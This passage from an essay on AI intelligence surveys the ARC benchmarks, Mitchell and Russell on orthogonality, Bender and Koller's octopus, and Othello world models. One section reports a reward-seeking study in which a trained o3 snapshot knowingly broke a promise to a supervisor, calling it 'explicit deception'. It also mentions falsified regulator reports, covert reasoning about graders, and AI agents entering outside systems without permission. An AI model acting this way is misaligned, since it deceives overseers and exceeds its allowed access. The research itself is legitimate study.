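Priors are the relevant knowledge the system starts with, and experience is the relevant new information it receives. Generalization difficulty is higher when the training examples do less to determine what to do in the test. The full measure averages the scores over a chosen range of tasks, giving more weight to the tasks people value. Suppose two programs become equally skilled at the same game, and both start with priors worth 0.1. If one needs experience worth 0.1 and the other needs 0.9, their priors and experience add up to 0.2 and 1. Each program's score is divided by its total, so the first is five times as intelligent on this task.

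This keeps the essay's best idea, that intelligence depends on the situations it has to deal with. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Chollet said that in a predictable enough world, evolution would have written the right behavior into our genes, as it has for many insects, and we would not need intelligence.

### How the ARC tests work

The exact formula depends on the lengths of the shortest possible programs, which no general method can compute. Chollet therefore proposed a practical test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which has 1,000 puzzles made of colored grids. Each puzzle shows about three examples of an input grid with the correct output grid, and then a new input. The test-taker has to work out the rule and gets three attempts to draw the output with every cell correct.

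The puzzles contain no words and assume only knowledge that Chollet believed to be nearly inborn in humans. People expect objects to hold together and persist, see some things as pursuing goals, and grasp small numbers and simple geometry. Chollet kept 200 of the puzzles secret so that developers could not solve them by hand and program in the answers.

In one of his sample puzzles, a red object moves toward a blue one until they touch. A simplified version could use a single row of eight cells. In the first example, red starts in cell 1, blue is in cell 6, and red ends in cell 5. The rule might be that red moves four cells to the right. In the second example, red starts in cell 2, blue is in cell 8, and red ends in cell 7. Red has moved five cells this time, which rules out a fixed move of four, but red could still be moving right until something blocks it. In the test, red starts in cell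 5 and blue is in cell 1. A person sees that red should move left and stop in cell 2, although it moved right in both examples.

Chollet wrote in 2019 that no existing machine learning technique, including deep learning, seemed able to approach ARC. He warned that his hopes for the test were "highly speculative". Newell once hoped that work on chess would reveal how people think, but it mainly produced good chess programs.

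Chollet turned his critique into a test himself, and it led other people to do research. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, reports in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that 913 teams entered the first competition in 2020. The winner solved about 20 percent of the secret puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024, 1,430 teams entered, and the best score rose to 53.5 percent with the help of test-time training, in which a model keeps learning from each puzzle's examples while trying to solve it.

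### From o3 to GPT-6 Astra

Larger language models had barely raised scores, from 0 percent for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5 percent for GPT-4o in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 percent, and 87.5 percent with 172 times as much computing power, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). The lower score cost about $26 per puzzle and the higher one about $4,560, while a person would solve a puzzle for about $5. OpenAI had trained o3 on three quarters of the public training puzzles, and nobody outside the company knew how much this had helped.

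Chollet called the result a "genuine breakthrough" and wrote that all intuitions about AI's abilities would have to change. In his view, earlier language models could only retrieve and apply patterns they had stored, whereas o3 could combine them into something new. He suspected it did this by searching through many possible chains of reasoning. He saw this as proof that progress required new ideas and not just larger models. But he did not think o3 had general intelligence, since it still failed some very easy puzzles. He wrote that general intelligence would have arrived when nobody could invent tasks that were easy for ordinary people and hard for AI.

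The foundation released harder puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025, and the best competition entry that year scored 24 percent. The foundation also came to suspect that the largest models had been trained on a lot of similar material. It tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on grids of numbers without explaining which color each number stood for, but the model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, as ARC does.

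ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but gets no instructions and has to discover the goal. The score depends on how many actions the player needs to finish each level. If the human baseline is h actions and the AI takes a actions, the level earns (h/a)², up to a cap slightly above 100 percent. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25 percent, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1 percent. Later levels count for more.

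ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) gave the results as "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The best model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 percent. The human figure is misleading. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept a game if at least two of them finished it, so a typical person would not score 100 percent. Squaring the efficiency ratio also makes an inefficient player look worse than the plain ratio would. The gap was still real, because the foundation stopped a model only once it had used five times the human number of actions, and a model that just managed to finish every level at that limit would have scored about 4 percent.

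The gap closed within six months. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7 percent in the standard set-up, which is the same for all companies' models, and 99.9 percent in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the standard set-up, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The other set-up preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. In that set-up, at its highest reasoning setting, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines in this respect.

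The higher score seems the better guide to what Astra can do, because people who play a game also remember what they were thinking a minute ago. Preserving a model's reasoning gives it no information about the game, unlike the software written for particular games that the foundation had good reason to distrust. In one case, such software raised Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97.1 percent on one game and left it at 0 on another. People are still much cheaper. The run that scored 99.9 percent cost nearly $19,000 for 55 games, or about $340 each, while human testers earned roughly $13 per game before bonuses.

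AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, responded to Astra's release by saying that "AGI has arrived", and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. Neither defined the term. ARC Prize did not agree that Astra had general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, while the real world is more open-ended. The foundation had already said when it launched the test that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence. The tests can therefore reveal an ability that machines lack, but they can't show that nothing else is missing.

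Others have questioned whether such tests measure general intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the possibility that ARC measures only aptitude for one class of puzzle. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues against placing minds on a single line from less to more intelligent. On that view, a system can be brilliant overall and still fail an obvious task, so neither such a failure nor an excellent score on one kind of test proves much about its general intelligence. This counts against Chollet's suggestion that an AI that fails easy puzzles is less than generally intelligent.

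### Bottlenecks since 2017

Astra's results count heavily against the idea that machines cannot adapt to unfamiliar situations, but the bottleneck claim is a separate one. *ARC-AGI-3* makes a narrower version of it, describing models as "bottlenecked by human intelligence". People still had to supply knowledge of each new field and a way to check the answers. ARC Prize is now considering how to test for recursive self-improvement, which Chollet always accepted as real while denying that it would lead to an intelligence explosion.

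The best-known recent argument about bottlenecks is "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They distinguish inventing AI methods from building useful products and from adopting those products, which depends on how fast people and organizations can change. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign their buildings and ways of working around it. Like Chollet, Narayanan and Kapoor think that human power comes largely from tools. Their argument gives good reason to expect AI to transform the economy slowly, but less reason to doubt an intelligence explosion, which could happen inside a single company before hospitals and factories had adopted the technology.

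In 2017 Chollet wrote that mathematics was not advancing much faster than in 1920, but in the autumn of 2026 AI systems settled several problems that had been open for decades. Mathematicians need no laboratory, and a computer can check a formal proof, so a fast thinker faces fewer delays. AI research depends more on experiments, which take time and expensive computers. Rapid progress in mathematics is therefore weak evidence that an AI could improve itself just as quickly.

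## Melanie Mitchell on goals and common sense

Chollet thought that intelligence depends on a body and a culture, and concluded that AI would not improve explosively. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, started from much the same idea and argued instead that a machine clever enough to endanger humanity would have too much sense to pursue a goal that did so. If she is right, the orthogonality thesis is false, because some goals are incompatible with high intelligence.

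Her main example came from Stuart Russell, who had asked readers of The New York Times to imagine a superintelligent climate control system. Its operators tell it to restore carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels, and it decides to do this by reducing the human population to zero. Mitchell (2019) replied in the same newspaper, in *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’*, that such a machine was a fantasy. It would be far better than any human at "general wisdom and social skills" but still lack ordinary common sense.

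### The argument against orthogonality

Mitchell argues that a machine could outwit humanity only if it had general intelligence, not just skill at one task. In humans, she says, general intelligence is inseparable from emotions, desires, a sense of self and common sense. She thinks the same would be true of machines, so programmers could not simply insert a goal into an intelligent one. Its goals would develop as it took part in human society, and its pursuit of them would be "tempered by the common sense, values and social judgment" that general intelligence requires.

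Most of the evidence concerns the claim about humans. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) lists the belief that intelligence is all in the brain among four fallacies that make people overconfident about AI. She cites findings that the brain structures used for thinking have many links to those used for sensing and moving. People also describe abstract things in bodily terms, such as "grasping" an idea. She suspects that emotions and "irrational" biases, which look like defects, make people capable social beings rather than narrow savants.

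The step from humans to machines has much less support. According to a summary of one of Mitchell's talks in *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), a workshop report, it would be too hasty to dismiss these features as quirks of human design, since any general intelligence might need them. That is fair, but assuming that every general intelligence does need them would be just as hasty. Mitchell wrote in 2019, "I can't prove it", and in 2021 she said only that it was not at all clear that the features could be separated. Her argument gives us a reason to doubt the orthogonality thesis but does not refute it.

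She also borrowed an argument from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who asked in 1979 whether a thinking computer would be able to add fast and answered, "perhaps not". Human neurons do elaborate calculations, but people can't use those calculations to add up a grocery bill. A thinking machine might likewise be unable to use the speed of its own circuits. Hofstadter was partly right about language models, since early ones were bad at multiplying long numbers. But developers soon let them write and run short programs, which let them use the computer's speed for arithmetic.

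The last step is the weakest. Some people with bodies, emotions and a social upbringing have organized genocides. Mitchell could answer that those people were not blindly following a badly worded instruction, but the case for AI risk requires only that a machine's goals be terrible for humans, whether or not they are silly. She also lists desires and a strong sense of autonomy among the things that come with intelligence, and a machine that had these might be harder to control.

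### Russell's reply

Russell had already answered a similar objection from Rodney Brooks, who built robots that act without plans. Brooks thought that any program smart enough to subvert human society would understand the problems it was causing people. In his October 2019 article *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, Russell agreed that the machine might understand these problems perfectly well. But if its objective left out something people value, he wrote, the resulting problems would be "none of its concern."

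This is the right distinction. A con artist has to know what the victim hopes for and fears, and that knowledge makes the fraud more effective. Russell's own example is less helpful. He points out that a self-driving car will not start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17 because it has become a better driver. Mitchell could agree, because a car that drives well does not have general intelligence.

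Russell's reply also assumes that a machine will have a fixed objective supplied by its designers, which Mitchell says a general intelligence would not have. He calls this arrangement the standard model of AI and wants to abandon it. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) proposes machines that are uncertain about the true objective. Mitchell has written about a related technique, in which a machine infers goals by watching people. In a column that the Santa Fe Institute quotes, she says that machines will have to grasp humanlike concepts before anyone can teach them ethical ones. She and Russell both want machines to learn what people value, but they disagree about whether a highly intelligent machine would come to share those values even if its designers had failed to arrange it.

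Russell and Mitchell debated on a podcast in February 2021, with Russell defending a motion that called the pursuit of true AI a major existential risk (Center for Human-Compatible AI, *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates*, 2021). Mitchell said it would be a mistake to call a machine superhumanly intelligent if it burned up all the energy in the universe to carry out some simple task. *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, a LessWrong post, concluded that Russell used "intelligence" to mean the ability to steer the future toward a wide variety of goals, while Mitchell used it to mean something closer to being friendly or helpful.

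The post is right about that exchange. If intelligence includes good judgment by definition, the machine in Mitchell's example is not intelligent, but the energy is still gone. However, Mitchell also claims in her 2019 article that a machine without common sense would not be capable enough to take over, and redefining intelligence does not answer that claim. It is plausible where common sense means knowledge, since a machine can hardly manipulate people it does not understand. But a machine could have all the necessary knowledge and still lack human values. A commenter on the post compared this to people who discover what their parents wanted them to want and go on wanting something else.

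Another LessWrong post, *The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence*, sides with Russell here but finds something useful in Mitchell's position. Risk writers used to worry that an AI would become very capable so suddenly that its designers would have to specify its goals before it had learned anything. But neural networks have turned out to improve fairly predictably during training, so developers can pause when a network already represents much of what people value but is not yet dangerous, and train it to pursue those values. Training with human ratings works partly this way. It can rely on a limited number of judgments because the model has already learned the relevant concepts from text. Understanding people does not make a machine care about them, but it probably makes it easier to train the machine to care.

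### The Munk debate of 2023

Mitchell repeated her argument at a debate before a large audience in Toronto on June 22, 2023. She and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who then worked at Meta, opposed the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark defended the motion. In her opening statement, Mitchell returned to the hypothetical machine that eliminates people to fix the climate, and called it an example of "the fallacy of dumb superintelligence". Richard Loosemore, a critic of the risk argument, seems to have coined that phrase by 2012.

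All four speakers gave interviews to The Hub, a Canadian news outlet, shortly before they went on stage. Bengio argued from instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to preserve itself and control its surroundings. LeCun said that humans try to dominate each other because they evolved as social animals with hierarchies. Orangutans did not evolve this way and have no desire to dominate, he said, so engineers could build machines without that desire. This does not answer Bengio, because his argument does not depend on machines wanting to dominate.

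Mitchell said of existing systems, "They have no desires. They don't want anything." She thought catastrophe could plausibly come only from deliberate misuse, which she expected society to be resilient enough to withstand. Her remark about desires resembles Searle's claim that computers have no real motives, and the same reply applies, since a machine can do damage without wanting to.

Mitchell's argument in the interview also fits awkwardly with her argument from 2019. In 2019 she argued that future machines would be safe because they would have a rich mental life, including desires shaped by society, but in the interview she argued that present machines were safe because they had no mental life. Neither argument covers the machine that risk writers worry about most, which has no feelings but can carry out long and complicated plans. Mitchell needs to show that nobody could build such a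 machine.

Before the debate, 67 percent of the audience supported the motion and 33 percent opposed it, according to *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) reports a three-point swing toward Mitchell and LeCun, which made them the winners although most of the audience still disagreed with them. The voting system had failed at the end, and a commenter on the *Did Bengio and Tegmark* post wondered whether such a small change meant anything. Munk Debates (2023) announced that only 3 percent of the audience had changed their opinions, but this does not follow from the swing, because changes in opposite directions cancel out.

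### Can ability and common sense come apart?

Some of Mitchell's own evidence suggests that they can. Her 2026 Yale Review essay, *Jagged Intelligence*, discusses the uneven abilities of language models. One of its examples is a word problem about a boy who picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, when five of them are smaller than average. The answer is 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. Researchers at Apple found that irrelevant details like the kiwis' size made several models do much worse.

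Mitchell reasonably takes such mistakes as a sign that the models lack a human understanding of the world. She also notes that large AI systems have earned gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. If a system can do so well at mathematics and still make mistakes about a small kiwi, it can be very capable without having common sense. She can reply that such a system does not have general intelligence, but then a machine may not need general intelligence to be dangerous, which casts doubt on the first step of her argument.

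Mistakes about kiwis are failures of understanding, but testing Russell's reply requires a system that understands what people want and does something else. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for this behavior in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for deception and similar behavior. They were not testing Mitchell's argument, but their results are relevant to it.

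The study concerns reinforcement learning in which the reward comes from an automated grader that scores a model's attempts at tasks. Developers hope the model will learn to do what they intend, but it might instead learn to do whatever it expects the grader to reward, which the study calls reward-seeking. The two are hard to tell apart because a good grader usually rewards what the developers intend.

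Højmark and colleagues separated them by giving models false beliefs. They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented memos, news articles and style guides. One copy learned, for example, that the grader preferred double quotation marks in computer code and that users preferred single ones. The other copy learned the reverse. Both then wrote code. If each copy used the marks it had learned the grader preferred, the model was following the grader's preference rather than the users'.

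The documents described what each party wanted but never how an AI behaved, so the copies had no behavior to imitate. Telling the model about the preferences in a prompt would have been easier, but a capable model might recognize this as a test. The preferences also had to conflict, because in early experiments that described only one party's wishes, models tended to infer that everyone else wanted the same thing.

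To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified the right target, although the version trained to please users still leaned slightly toward the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. The check modestly demonstrates the orthogonality thesis, since the researchers gave the same underlying model three different aims. It also suggests that some aims are harder to instill than others, which is consistent with the thesis.

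They then examined four snapshots of OpenAI's o3, taken at different points in a training run that included no safety training. On average over 14 sets of coding tasks, later snapshots favored the grader more, whether it conflicted with the users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. Their preferences changed comparatively little in conflicts that did not involve the grader.

The wrong quotation marks harm nobody, so the researchers also tested honesty. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty, and the other learned the opposite. The model then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. The late snapshot broke it 87 percent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 percent when it had learned that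 the grader rewarded honesty. For the early snapshot, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. The belief that the grader rewarded finishing therefore multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 early in training and by roughly 70 later. The researchers found a similar pattern in a task that gave the model an incentive to falsify reports to a regulator.

In one transcript, which the researchers picked as a clear example, the late snapshot recalled that the leadership regarded any broken commitment as a failure. It described its planned action as "explicit deception" and then carried it out. This closely resembles the machine Russell described, which knows what people want and is not moved by it. In another transcript, about quotation marks, however, the model recalled only the grader's preference, so it may not have been overriding a wish it had in mind. Still, the study is good evidence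 that trained models can know what people want without caring about it, and it counts against the idea that a machine that understands human wishes will respect them.

It is less clear how far the result extends. Højmark and colleagues studied one training run, mostly with short programming tasks, and training a model on false documents may change more than its beliefs. OpenAI's safety training might also have reduced the effect. But more capable models show signs of something similar. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that, as training went on, Claude Fable 5 increasingly reasoned about graders without saying so. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward. In 2026, AI agents also entered outside computer systems without permission. These incidents, some of which Anthropic reviewed in "An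 alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents" (September 2026), suggest that capable systems can pursue a task past limits that people care about.

Even more capable systems might develop the integrated values that Mitchell expects. In the o3 run, more training widened the gap between what the model knew and what it did, but a single run cannot show what will happen over several generations of models. Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to grow, because pleasing the grader works on almost any task. Mitchell could also say that her claim was about machines that grow up in human society, and that a program trained on text and test scores has not done so. Her claim would then survive, but it would offer little comfort about the machines that companies are building.

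She would probably also deny that these models have goals at all. In 2021 she warned against what McDermott, the critic of Penrose, had called wishful mnemonics, names such as "UNDERSTAND" that programmers give to parts of a program in the hope that the names will prove accurate. He advised using a name like "G0034" instead and seeing whether anyone could tell that the part had to do with understanding. The study does not settle whether o3 wanted anything in Mitchell's sense, which involves feelings and a self. But its measure of reward-seeking depends only on how a model's behavior changes with what it has learned about the grader. Calling that tendency G0034 would not change the finding that the late snapshot broke its promise 87 percent of the time.

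## Language models and meaning without a body

Mitchell argued about machines that nobody had built yet, while the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller wrote about machines that already existed. They argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a language model cannot learn what words mean from text alone, however much text it gets. ("NLU" is short for natural language understanding.) They discussed Searle's Chinese room but, unlike Searle, predicted that a program trained only on text would eventually reveal its lack of understanding in its answers.

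### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller use "form" for the observable side of language, such as marks on a page or sounds, and "meaning" for the relation between form and something outside language. They write meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is an intent that a speaker can use e to convey. For example, "Open the window!" is paired with the intent that someone open a particular window, and the window is not a piece of language. To understand an expression is to recover i from e. A language model is trained only on expressions, and Bender and Koller hold that these do not contain enough information to reconstruct the intents.

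In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate islands and exchange messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict how B will answer A. One day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to answer similar messages that way. Then an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus can't help because it doesn't know what a bear or a stick is.

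The octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment has a body, but it has no link between the words and the things on the islands. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem and pointed out that nobody could learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only in Chinese. Bender and Koller accepted that a system might learn some meaning from text paired with photographs, so their argument does not require a machine to have a body.

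They also cited research finding that Dutch children who watch German television don't learn German from it, and that infants learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds from a live speaker but not from television or radio. This is good evidence about children, but a machine that reads far more than any child hears may be able to learn differently.

Bender and Koller tried the bear problem on GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. In one run it recommended punching the bear with a stick and then running to the store. They also asked it to continue "Three plus five equals" five times. It answered seven, six, ten and five in four of the runs and gave no number in the other. They thought this sum was beyond "any pure LM", or any system trained only to predict text.

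GPT-3, which was also trained only to predict text, came out that summer. The blogger Gwern Branwen gave it several of the prompts. It got the arithmetic right and, with some coaxing, produced reasonable advice about the bear. In *To Dissect an Octopus*, Julian Michael, then a doctoral student, wrote that he thought these successes missed the point, because the octopus story was meant to illustrate what text leaves out, not to serve as an exam (Michael 2020). Koller had explained that "unrestricted communication will eventually expose" a learner that has seen only form.

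As Michael noted, this is a weak claim, because it is true if the learner fails even one test. No single success can refute it. Failures are also hard to interpret. The language model BERT completed "A robin is not a ..." with "robin" and "bird", but it was trained to predict words that people write, not to make true statements. Bender and Koller's more specific forecast about arithmetic was wrong.

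### Stochastic parrots

Bender next worked with Timnit Gebru, who co-led an AI ethics team at Google, on a broader criticism of large language models, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021). "Stochastic" means governed by chance. The paper described such a model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to probabilities, without reference to meaning, and said that the text it generates is not grounded in "any model of the world".

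Much of the paper concerns social harm. Developers had chosen GPT-2's training text by following links from Reddit, where 67 percent of American users were men and 64 percent were under 30. Filters that removed pages containing any of about 400 offensive words also removed pages where gay and transgender people used some of those words about themselves. Extremists could fill message boards with generated text to make recruits think others shared their views. Israeli police had arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" into Hebrew as "attack them". Bender, Gebru and colleagues also objected to the cost of large models and to training data too large to document.

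Most of these complaints do not depend on whether language models understand anything. A model that understood every word could still repeat prejudices from its training text or write propaganda on request. The complaint about misdirected research does depend on it, because if models pass tests of understanding without understanding, researchers who work to raise their scores may be getting no closer to machines that understand. The paper's warning about accountability depends on it only partly. Readers tend to assume that someone is accountable for fluent text, and this can mislead them even if the model understands the text.

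According to Science for the People's *Stochastic Parrots*, Google fired Gebru after she refused to withdraw her name from the paper, nine days before the conference accepted it. Google said she had resigned.

Nineteen current and former language researchers described the period to Quanta Magazine (2025). Kalika Bali of Microsoft Research India recalled that the field suddenly began to worry about having neglected all but the top five languages. She welcomed the paper but disliked how researchers took sides over it. Her account suggests that the paper's social criticism had some effect, though she did not say it caused the change. Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, set out to expose GPT-3 as "a party trick" by asking it logic questions. After several attempts, he had to tell his research group that it was much more than that.

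### A board inside the network

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) cited Bender and Koller among those who thought that learning to predict sequences was inherently limiting. They ran an experiment to test whether a network could build a model of something it had never observed. They used the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 by 8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change color.

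Li and colleagues trained a small language model on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as F4. Nobody told the network that there was a board, that F4 is next to F5 or that discs have colors. The trained network continued new games with a legal move 99.99 percent of the time, compared with about 7 percent for an untrained copy. To check that it had not just memorized games, they trained another copy on data that excluded every game opening on C5, one of the four possible first moves. That copy's error rate was still only 0.02 percent.

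They then trained a separate program, called a probe, to read the state of the board from the network's internal activity. At the best layer, the probe got 1.7 percent of squares wrong, compared with about 26 percent for a probe trained on a network with random weights.

A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Li and colleagues also altered the network's activity until the probe showed a different board, for example one with a black disc in place of a white one. The network mostly switched to moves that were legal on the altered board. It averaged 0.12 errors per position, counting both missed legal moves and illegal ones, compared with about 2.7 if the change had had no effect.

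Li's probe was itself a small neural network, so it may have been computing some of the board state rather than just reading it. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network uses a simpler code, labeling discs "mine" and "yours" from the point of view of the player whose turn it is. A probe that only computes weighted sums can read these labels with up to 99.6 percent accuracy, but its accuracy is only about 75 percent for black and white. This is because "mine" means black on odd moves and white on even ones, and a weighted sum cannot make that switch. Nanda and colleagues could also flip a disc in the network's model of the board by adding the right list of numbers to the network's activity.

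Later work extended and complicated the result. In "Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis" (2025), Yuan and Søgaard trained seven different language models on the game and found that they learned similar features of the board. But Nanda and colleagues had noticed that, from about the middle of the game, their network often computed the legal moves before it had finished computing the board, so it probably used shortcuts as well. In "Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained models on taxi routes through Manhattan. The models gave good directions, but the street map implied by their answers contained impossible streets, and they did much worse when forced to take detours. Good predictions therefore don't prove that a model has an accurate inner model.

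The Othello network still refutes the general claim that training on sequences cannot produce a model of whatever underlies them. Bender and Koller allowed that people can talk about abstract worlds, such as bank accounts and computer file systems. A board position is much the same kind of thing, which weakens any objection from them that an Othello board is not the world.

Skeptics have a better reply, which is that the same lists of moves could describe towns changing hands in a war that followed the rules of Othello. The network would learn the same structure, and nothing inside it would determine whether that structure was about discs or towns. The researchers knew it was about discs because they knew the moves came from a board game.

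Ordinary text contains a lot of structure too. If travelers mention that the straight-line distances between three towns are 3, 4 and 5 miles, someone who has never left home can work out that the towns form a right-angled triangle. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, in "Language Models Represent Space and Time" (2023), found that simple probes could recover the approximate latitude and longitude of places from the internal activations of language models. An octopus that had overheard enough about ropes, sticks and bears could work out how to make a spear, even if it could not recognize a bear by sight. Bender and Koller thought it would have to memorize infinitely many replies, because people always have new things to say, but it could learn general rules instead, as children do when they learn to add numbers they have never added before.

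### Borrowed grounding

The rich structure of text does not settle whether the meaning belongs to the model or only to the people who wrote the text. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that models get around the grounding problem without solving it. People who have seen snow write about it, a model with no direct access to snow learns from what they wrote, and readers who have seen snow interpret the output.

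Floridi and colleagues mathematically compare two sets of statements. For a question asked in a situation h, P_human(h) contains what an ideally informed person could conclude from reliable sources, and P_AI(h) contains what a reader takes the model's answer to state. The answer is sound if P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h), which means that the sources support everything it states. If the sources list a museum as opening at ten and closed on Mondays, the answer "It opens at ten" is sound, but adding "and is free" makes it unsound, even if admission happens to be free. Floridi and colleagues call unsupported statements hallucinations and consider them intrinsic to how language models work.

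The term "borrowed grounding" fits a model that only reads and writes text, but people borrow most of their grounding too. What they know about Julius Caesar, for example, comes largely from books. Unlike a text-only model, people can also check some words against their own experience, and a model with a camera can begin to do the same.

*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) examines two ways of arguing that language models have no minds. One is based on uneven performance, and holds that a model with some ability would succeed at every task that requires only that ability, so a failure makes the ability less likely. But failures can have other causes. Models have miscounted the letter r in "strawberry" because their software may split the word into "str", "aw" and "berry", so that the model doesn't receive the individual letters. People make odd mistakes too.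 When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many answer without noticing that it was Noah's ark.

The other argument appeals to how the models were made, for example that they only learned to predict words. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that neither argument is decisive. This seems right, since a student who studies only to pass an exam may still learn chemistry. They conclude that one can reasonably attribute beliefs and desires to language models in an undemanding sense, but advise much more caution about consciousness.

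Their starting point is that something that behaves as if it has a mind probably has one, unless there is a reason to think otherwise. Bender and Koller would say the octopus story is such a reason, because A alone gives the octopus's replies their meaning. That is plausible for "Cool idea, great job!" but much less so when a model writes a computer program that does what the user asked, because whether a program works doesn't depend on how generously the user reads it.

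### World models, experience and robots

Some AI researchers, of whom Yann LeCun is the best known, agree that text is not enough, but they mostly reached this view independently of the philosophers. LeCun estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has received about 20 megabytes per second through the eyes. That comes to roughly 10¹⁵ bytes, about fifty times as much data as the text used to train a large language model. But most of what the eyes receive is repetitive, and children born blind also grow up intelligent, which weakens the comparison.

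LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" (2022) proposed building systems around a world model, which predicts what will happen next and what an action would change. The design turns the visible part of a video into a compact summary and predicts the summary of the missing part, so it can ignore details such as the exact movement of leaves. In 2025 his group at Meta trained a model called V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video. After training on a further 62 hours of robot recordings, the model could plan how to pick up and move objects in laboratories that were not in its training data. LeCun then left Meta to found a company based on this approach.

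LeCun credits the idea of world models to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who wrote about them in 1943, and to control engineering. His one documented link with philosophy is "AI and the Limits of Language", an essay he published with the philosopher Jacob Browning in 2022, which argued that a system trained on language alone would never approach human intelligence. But LeCun had already been promoting prediction from video for years. His program also contradicts Rodney Brooks, who wanted robots to do without an inner model of the world.

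David Silver and Richard Sutton, leading researchers in reinforcement learning, make a different case against relying on human text in "Welcome to the Era of Experience" (2025). They argue that a system trained to imitate human reasoning 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and that to discover the mistake it would have had to act, observe the results and learn from them. Their main example is AlphaProof, a mathematics program that started with about 100,000 human proofs and then generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. AlphaProof learned from experience, but without a body or a physical world. Sutton has traced reinforcement learning to the psychology of animal learning and to control theory. If there was any influence between him and Dreyfus, it was probably Sutton who influenced Dreyfus, since Dreyfus invoked reinforcement learning in 2007.

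Robotics researchers have addressed grounding most directly. Google's SayCan (2022) scored each action a robot could take by multiplying two probabilities: a language model's estimate that the action was a useful next step, and an estimate, learned from the robot's practice, that the robot could carry it out. Suppose someone has spilled a drink and there is no vacuum cleaner nearby. The language model gives "pick up the vacuum cleaner" 0.5 and "pick up the sponge" 0.3, but the robot's estimated chance of success is 0.1 for the vacuum cleaner and 0.9 for the sponge. The products are 0.05 and 0.27, so the robot reaches for the sponge. A year later, Google DeepMind's RT-2 combined both kinds of knowledge in one network, which produced movements the same way it produced words. When told to pick up the extinct animal, it chose a toy dinosaur, a task it had not been trained on.

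The SayCan paper calls the robot's estimates "affordances", a term the psychologist James Gibson coined for the actions that surroundings make possible. Embodied critics also admire Gibson, but the paper's debt is to him rather than to them. The builders of these projects wanted robots to follow instructions, and no known testimony traces any of their work to Dreyfus, Searle or the octopus thought experiment.

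### Present harms and future dangers

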